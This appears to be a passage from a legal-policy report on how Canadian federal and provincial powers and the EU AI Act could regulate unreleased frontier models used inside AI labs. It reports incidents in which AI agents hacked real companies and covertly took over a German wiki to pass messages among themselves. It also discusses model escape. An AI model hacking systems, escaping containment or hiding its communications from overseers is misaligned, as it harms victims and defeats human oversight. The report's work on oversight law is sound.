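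On present evidence, a containment law has a reasonable chance of being upheld, but a general law on AI risk has a poor one. Rules against the theft of weights would fit well in a containment law, because a stolen model can be used anywhere. A limit on automated AI research is harder to justify, because the government would have to show how faster research is linked to a model's escape. Rules on staff misuse or customers' private data would probably remain provincial, unless Parliament relied on another power.

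The need for a narrow subject weakens Macfarlane's argument about flexibility. Parliament could let a regulator update technical standards as models changed, but it couldn't use a containment law to regulate unrelated AI problems that arose later. If Parliament defined the subject broadly enough to do that, the law would be more likely to fail.

### Nuclear energy and declared works

The Supreme Court of Canada accepted nuclear energy as a matter of national concern in *Ontario Hydro v. Ontario (Labour Relations Board)* (1993). The Court ruled 4–3 that federal rather than provincial labour law applied to staff at the province's nuclear power stations, because Parliament's power over the stations included their staff. The dissenting judges accepted federal control of nuclear energy but thought labour relations were a separate matter.

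The danger of nuclear power justified federal control even though a provincial utility ran the stations to supply electricity within the province. Canada's nuclear licensing system, like the US one, applies to possession and use, so an operator needs a licence even if it sells nothing. Unlike a reactor, a model is easy to copy. An AI lab could object to the comparison on that basis, but easy copying also strengthens the case that one province's failure to regulate would endanger the others.

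#### Declaring data centres to be federal works

*Ontario Hydro* also rested on Parliament's power under section 92(10)(c) of the Constitution Act, 1867 to take control of a "work" inside a single province by declaring it to be for the general advantage of Canada. Parliament had made such a declaration for nuclear facilities.

Parliament did the same with grain elevators after the Supreme Court of Canada struck down its rules for them in *Eastern Terminal Elevator* in 1925.

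A declaration could solve much of the problem with Lab B. Parliament could declare every data centre above a certain computing capacity to be a federal work, and then regulate what operators and tenants do there. It probably couldn't declare a set of model weights to be a work, because courts have treated "works" as physical things. Parliament would not have to prove that the provinces were unable to act, because courts have generally left that judgement to it.

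Coverage would still be uneven. Training a frontier model takes a very large data centre, but a lab might run the finished model in a smaller one that fell below the threshold. A declaration also would not cover a Canadian employee's use of a model located in another country. A threshold low enough to cover every computer that could run a frontier model would also bring data centres that serve banks, hospitals and shops under federal jurisdiction.

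The main difficulty is political. A declaration lets Parliament take over something that a province would otherwise control, without that province's consent. Parliament has made hundreds of declarations, mostly for railways, but has used the power sparingly in recent decades. Quebec and Alberta would probably object to a new one covering data centres.

### Emergencies, defence and treaties

Parliament can also override the normal division of powers during an emergency. In the *Anti-Inflation Reference* (1976), the Court upheld federal controls on wages and prices because Parliament had a rational basis for believing that inflation had become a national crisis. An emergency law must be temporary, so it could shut down a dangerous internal model for a few months but couldn't create a permanent inspection system that might find such a model earlier.

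The defence power in section 91(7) could support rules on protecting model weights from foreign governments. The Defence Production Act already requires people to register before they examine or possess certain military goods and technology in Canada. If the government added frontier model weights to the list of controlled goods, Lab B would have to register even though it sold nothing. The rule would fit models with serious military or hacking abilities much better than it would fit a model that only helped with AI research.

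Signing a treaty would not give Parliament new powers. In the 1930s, Canada ratified international labour conventions, and Parliament passed laws on working hours, weekly rest and minimum wages to implement them. In the *Labour Conventions* case (1937), the Privy Council struck down those laws because the subjects belonged to the provinces. If Canada and the United States both signed a treaty on automated AI research, Congress could rely on *Missouri v. Holland* to implement it, but Parliament would have to use a power it already had or ask the provinces to pass their own laws.

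A treaty on containing frontier models could still help the government in court, because Canadian courts consider a subject's international importance when they apply the national concern test. The treaty would be evidence that containment differs from local business regulation.

### What the provinces could do alone

A province could require every lab within its borders to test and contain its internal models, whether or not the lab sold them. Provincial power over property and civil rights is broad enough for that, and a province can enforce its valid laws with fines or imprisonment. It could copy California's SB 53 but leave out the revenue test, so that the law covered Lab B, and include no exemption for universities, so that it covered Lab C.

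Provinces could also cover risks from internal use that are harder for Parliament to reach. They regulate most workplaces, so they could protect employees who report a dangerous model and limit who may use it. They also regulate contracts and lawsuits, so they could make a lab pay for damage its agents caused, even if the victim cannot prove negligence.

Some provinces can also exert control through electricity. Since 2023, new connections of 5 megawatts or more in Quebec have needed the provincial government's approval. A data centre that trains frontier models would normally need several times that much power, so Quebec could attach safety conditions to its approval. A lab that had its own power supply or rented space in an existing data centre might avoid those conditions.

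Ontario passed a law in 2024 on how public bodies use AI. It could in principle apply to a public university's internal model, but most of its duties depend on regulations. Lab C might therefore come under a provincial AI law that didn't apply to Lab A or Lab B.

A province's power mostly stops at its border, so British Columbia can't tell a lab in Alberta how to run its models, even if a model's escape would harm people in British Columbia. Provinces also can't make criminal law. In *R. v. Morgentaler* (1993), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down Nova Scotia's ban on performing abortions outside hospitals because its real purpose was to suppress what the province saw as a wrong. A provincial ban on automated AI research would face a similar objection. A law that regulated the research as a business activity that could injure people or damage property would be more likely to be upheld.

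The strongest internal models are mostly in the United States, so Canada's federal and provincial governments could not supervise most of the important work. But if an American lab let engineers in Toronto use its unreleased model, Canadian law could apply to what those engineers did.

### Canadian policy in late 2026

By December 2026, the federal government had not proposed a law that used any of these powers to regulate unsold frontier models. When Evan Solomon became Canada's AI minister in 2025, he promised not to "over-index" on regulation and said Canada would not act alone if the United States and China were uninterested, according to paNOW, a Saskatchewan news site. The government has since become more active, mainly on chatbots, privacy and international cooperation.

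#### The June strategy

The government published *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from the federal industry department (ISED), on 4 June 2026. The strategy promises privacy and online safety laws and $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models. It also says Canada will work with frontier AI companies to protect Canadians and critical systems from cyber and national security threats.

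The institute could test an unreleased model if the lab agreed. According to Just Security, the strategy relies on companies to comply voluntarily and has no specific means of making them do so. A planned certification programme is for AI products in the marketplace, so it wouldn't cover a model that never became a product.

Max Jarvie, a technology lawyer, thinks the government deliberately left AI development largely unregulated to keep Canada attractive to developers. He says in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy* (Mach, 2026) that this risks letting companies develop the technology in a "more unshackled way", with the law dealing with harm afterwards. Waiting until harm occurs works better for a deepfake than for an escaped model, which the lab may be unable to retrieve.

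The strategy also puts public money into computing. In his launch speech, *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada's new national artificial intelligence strategy*, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised a public supercomputer for researchers and businesses and an additional $700 million to help smaller companies pay for computing. Ottawa could make containment and reporting a condition of using either one. This might cover Lab C's internal work without any new regulatory power, but Lab B could avoid the conditions by paying for computing with its investors' money.

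Later that month, the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology went further, calling for a comprehensive legal framework with an independent regulator and testing before deployment. Such a framework could cover internal models if it defined deployment to include a lab's own use, but the committee's recommendation doesn't bind the government.

#### Bill C-34 and the digital regulator

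The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* describes new safety duties that a Digital Safety Commission would enforce for social media and AI chatbot services. The chatbot rules include protocols for conversations about suicide, self-harm and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work needed* (2026).

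The bill doesn't depend on a sale, so a free chatbot can qualify. But a "chatbot service" must be available on a publicly accessible website or application, as arcanistzed points out in the blog post *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*. It must also be able to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. Lab A's public chatbot would probably qualify under the bill, but the unreleased model that writes the lab's code would not. Lab B and Lab C offer no public service, so they would have no duties under it.

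Even the public rules may take years to apply. DLA Piper (2026) noted in June that Parliament had not yet debated the bill and that later regulations would set most of the details. The Canadian Press reported that the new regulator would take about 18 months to set up once the bill passed.

In November, Solomon said that Canada was setting up a digital regulator that would "have teeth to hold big tech accountable" (reported in Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*). If he meant the Digital Safety Commission, its powers would not cover internal models, because the act it would enforce doesn't cover them. Parliament could extend the commission's mandate to internal models later, but would need to base the change on a constitutional power broad enough to support it.

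Privacy law is the main exception because Canada's existing privacy statute for businesses covers the *use* of personal information as well as its disclosure. It can therefore apply when Lab A runs customers' messages through an unsold model. Solomon has also introduced legislation that would give people a right to have data deleted. These rules address one risk of internal use, but they don't require a lab to contain the model or disclose what else it does.

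#### The proposed Technology Stability Board

Solomon acknowledged in the same remarks that frontier models might behave in ways their developers did not expect. He said he and Carney had proposed a Technology Stability Board, through which countries would cooperate on model testing, evaluation, incident reporting and release.

The proposed model is the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The FSB coordinates national financial authorities and promotes common policies (FSB, 2026), but it can't impose rules on a bank. A similar technology board could ask members to share reports of internal incidents, including escapes, but it could not order Lab B to submit a report or stop using a model.

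Carney has also compared AI risk with the 2008 financial crisis. In June, after a US export ban forced Anthropic to shut down two models, he warned about dependence on a few powerful systems, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. That danger comes from customers losing a model they rely on, so it gives little support to a rule for a model with no customers.

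On 22 September, Carney joined the European Commission and leaders and ministers from 20 other countries in calling for tighter control of frontier AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, writes that they want mandatory testing before release and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would verify compliance and bring governments together when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. The United States, China and the United Kingdom did not sign.

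A capability threshold could apply to Lab B even if a requirement to test before release never did, because a model can become dangerous before anyone outside the lab uses it. If Canada accepted a binding international threshold, the *Labour Conventions* rule would still require Parliament or the provinces to pass a law before the threshold bound any lab.

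## The European Union: a market law that covers a firm's own use

The European Union also regulates AI mainly through a power over trade, yet its AI Act covers some systems that a company builds for itself and never sells. Like Congress, the EU can legislate only under powers granted in a written text. The Act's preamble, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI ACT & UK AI Principles Navigator*, cites Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, on personal data, and Article 114, on the internal market. Article 114 supports most of the Act.

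### The limit on Article 114

Article 114 lets the EU harmonise national laws to make the internal market work. In 1998, the EU used it (under an earlier number) to ban nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. Germany challenged the ban, and the Court of Justice struck it down in *Germany v. Parliament and Council* (2000), the first *Tobacco Advertising* case.

The Court accepted that different national rules could obstruct trade in newspapers and magazines, which cross borders. But the directive also banned tobacco advertising in cinemas and on the posters, parasols and ashtrays used in hotels and cafés, and the Court found that this did not help trade in those products. A law based on Article 114 must genuinely aim to remove obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition, as the article is not a general power to regulate the internal market. If a law meets this test,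 protecting health can be a decisive reason for its content.

Like the café ashtray, an internal model doesn't cross a border. However, the Court does not require a cross-border link in every case that a valid law covers. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a volunteer in a Swedish parish published details about her colleagues on a web page. She argued that her hobby was not an economic activity, but the Court still applied the EU's data protection law, which rested on the same market power. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Raich*.

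The AI Act probably benefits from that reasoning, because it mostly regulates products that move between countries. An EU law that dealt only with internal AI research would be easier to challenge. Its defenders would need evidence that different national rules were distorting competition, for example by drawing labs to the most lenient country.

### Why the Act seems to cover an internal system

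The AI Act treats AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. A system is a model plus the software around it, such as an interface, tools and permissions.

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service in the Union, wherever they are based. Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". If Lab A gives its engineers in Paris a coding agent that it doesn't sell, it seems to have put a system into service. Pistillo, whose analysis for Apollo Research is the most detailed on this question, calls this reading reasonable because the Act doesn't expressly exclude internal use.

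Article 2(1)(b) also covers "deployers" in the Union, and the Act defines a deployer as anyone using an AI system under its own authority. A lab can therefore be a deployer without giving any outsider access, which is not the case under California's SB 53.

Most of the Act's duties for systems apply to listed high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, and AI research is not on the list. The duties that address loss of control and theft of weights are in a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Lab A could therefore concede that its research agent is a covered system and still have very few duties, unless the Act also covers the model inside it.

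### The two research exclusions

Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a developer specifically builds and uses for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says other systems used for research remain covered and treats product-oriented research separately.

The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo looks to the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under that regulation, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes improving a production process. By analogy, Article 2(6) would exclude from the Act a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the fault, but not an agent that makes the lab's training runs more efficient.

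Pistillo accepts that the analogy is imperfect. The Large Hadron Collider is scientific research on an enormous scale, and "scientific research" in the EU's data protection law is a broad term that includes privately funded technological development. Lab C has the best claim to the exclusion, if it built its model only for science. Lab B could argue that its research isn't product-oriented because it has no product, but research meant to produce a more capable model looks much more like developing a product than studying one, even if the lab hasn't decided whether to sell it.

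Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development *on* a system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. Suppose Lab A uses a finished model to train its successor. The exclusion covers the work on the successor, but it no longer covers the use of the finished model, which is already in service. This distinction could matter a lot for automated AI research, because a regulator can supervise the model doing the research without regulating every experiment.

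### The harder case of a general-purpose model

#### The reading against coverage

Article 2(1)(a) names two triggering events for systems but only one for general-purpose models, which is placing them on the market. Both appear in the same sentence, so the difference is hard to explain as an accident. Article 1 makes the same distinction. It lists rules for the placing on the market, putting into service and use of systems, according to the text in Springlex's *Artificial intelligence act*, but only for the placing on the market of models, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER I*.

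Article 3(63) supports the same reading, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On this reading, a lab could use its strongest model for years and have no obligations under the model chapter until release.

#### Apollo Research's argument

Pistillo's main reply relies on Recital 97, which says that when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Giving a model the code, computing power and tools it needs for research means building it into a system, so most internal models that do real work would count as placed on the market.

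Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover internal systems that contain narrow, weaker models but miss those that contain the most capable general ones.

The Act defines making a model available on the market as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A broader argument is that a lab's use of a model in its own business might meet this definition. Pistillo finds this argument less persuasive because it would remove most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

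A lab could object to relying on Recital 97, because a recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override it. Pistillo uses that rule against Recital 109, which seems to offer researchers a wider exemption than Article 2(6) does. The lab would argue that if a recital can't widen an exemption, it can't widen the Act's scope either. The best answer is that Recital 97 only explains what "placed on the market" means, but for that to succeed, a court would have to accept that the phrase is unclear enough to need explaining.

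#### The exception for purely internal processes

Recital 97 also contains an exception that weakens Apollo's argument. The duties for models should "in any case" not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and the use does not affect people's rights.

The Commission, the EU's executive, takes a middle position. According to its *General FAQ*, placing a model on the market includes using it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. The underlying guidelines, published on 18 July 2025, are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

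Under the Commission's reading, Lab A is probably covered if its European staff use the model. Lab A could argue that the model is helpful rather than essential, since the company could keep selling its current products without it. That argument weakens as the model writes more of the code that customers rely on. Lab A would also lose the exception if it ran customers' messages through the model in a way that affected their privacy rights.

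Lab B has no customers, so its research can't be essential to serving them. The Commission could say that a dangerous model affects everyone's rights, but under that reading the exception would hardly ever apply to a frontier model. Lab B would probably stay outside the model chapter unless it did something that affected particular people, such as training on Europeans' personal data.

### What the Code of Practice asks for, and when

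The Act's duties are broader than those in the US state laws. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, and it can't extend the Act to models that the Act doesn't cover.

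Much of the Code's safety chapter applies before release. A company that signs the chapter must write a safety and security framework and assess risks throughout the model's life. Under the measures Pistillo quotes, it may proceed with developing or *using* a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Unlike SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of the risks it covers.

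The company submits the detailed Model Report only when it places the model on the market. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models. If Lab A uses a model for nine months and then releases it, the Commission will learn about those nine months afterwards. If Lab A retires the model instead, the Commission may never get a report. Kwon and Casper conclude that for models used only internally, regulators see the company's general policy and any serious incidents, but not what the models can do.

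That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the argument from Recital 97, which Kwon and Casper also accept. If building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the Model Report should arguably be due when internal use begins. The Commission could close much of the gap by stating this, without any change to the Act.

### OpenAI's reports to Brussels

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). On 31 July, a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, as *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports.

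OpenAI's report to the Commission doesn't establish that it had a legal duty to report. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, but only once a model is on the market. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that, according to OpenAI, the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model. The attack also began during an evaluation, so OpenAI could invoke the exclusion for testing in Article 2(8). But it might still have had to report Sol's part in the attack if Sol was already on the EU market. OpenAI may have told the Commission because it thought it had to, or because it seemed wise.

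OpenAI did file a formal report about a different incident. Its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and written roughly 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. The Commission would not say when the report arrived. The Code sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nobody had shown measurable harm from the wiki takeover, so TNW found no deadline that obviously applied.

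Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the EU's AI Office, discovered the takeover. A reporting duty can't help until the lab notices what its agents are doing.

### The 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the provisions on internal use unchanged. It also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Commission's other guidance that summer, which Mayer Brown (2026) summarises, dealt with high-risk classification and transparency.

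With some exceptions, the amendment made the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, the sole enforcer of the rules for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Most internal research agents fit that description. The office can demand access to such a system, order the company to keep records, and inspect its premises in the Union.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine companies that break the rules for general-purpose models. The maximum, according to TNW, is €15 million or 3% of the company's annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A lab with no turnover, like Lab B, could therefore still be fined up to €15 million. The AI Office expects to keep relying mainly on technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose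 AI models under AI Act*.

### What American and Canadian drafters could borrow

The most useful phrase for Congress to borrow from the EU law is "for own use". Congress could define deployment to include putting a model into service for the developer's own use, so that a lab's first internal use would trigger the same duties as a release. The phrase should apply to models as well as systems and appear in the operative text. The EU did neither for general-purpose models, so whether its law covers their internal use depends largely on a recital. Congress would still need to show that it had the power to regulate internal use.

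US drafters could also omit a revenue test, as the EU does. The EU's duties for the riskiest models depend on training compute or on the Commission's view of a model's capabilities, so a lab that earns nothing can still be covered. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. If a US law applied that duty to training, whether or not the lab planned to release the model, officials would learn of Lab B's model before anything went wrong.

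A drafter could protect universities with an exemption modeled on Article 2(6), for systems built solely for scientific research. This could cover Lab C's safety experiments. To stop Lab B from claiming it too, the drafter should exclude research intended to produce more capable models.

Canada's government cited consistency with the EU as a reason for limiting its 2022 AI bill to systems that developers made available or used in trade. But the EU's definition of "putting into service" had included a firm's own use since the Commission's first proposal in 2021, so Canada could have aligned its bill with the EU and still covered internal systems expressly. Borrowing the EU's wording would not answer the *Labatt* objection to regulating a single industry, so Canada might do better to use that wording in a new, narrow bill on containment.

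### What a model run only outside the EU escapes

Suppose Lab A runs its strongest model in Texas and nobody in the EU uses it. The lab has not put a system into service in the Union and has no deployer there. Article 2(1)(c) can still apply if someone uses the system's *output* in the Union. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign lab that automates its research abroad and shares the results with staff in a European office. But Article 2(1)(c) covers only systems, so it doesn't by itself impose the evaluation, security and incident-reporting duties for general-purpose models.

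The Act might not cover a model that escaped into Europe either. If the Texas model broke into a French company's computers, the Commission could call the commands it ran there "output". But Recital 22 refers to output *intended* to be used in the Union, and the lab would not have intended this. French criminal and civil law would apply to the break-in, but only after it had happened.

The EU has more influence over Lab A if the company sells the next model in Europe. A company that signs the Code must outline in the model's report how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. The Commission might learn of the Texas model that way and ask about it. The Commission has no similar opportunity with Lab B, which sells nothing in Europe and has no office there for the AI Office to inspect.
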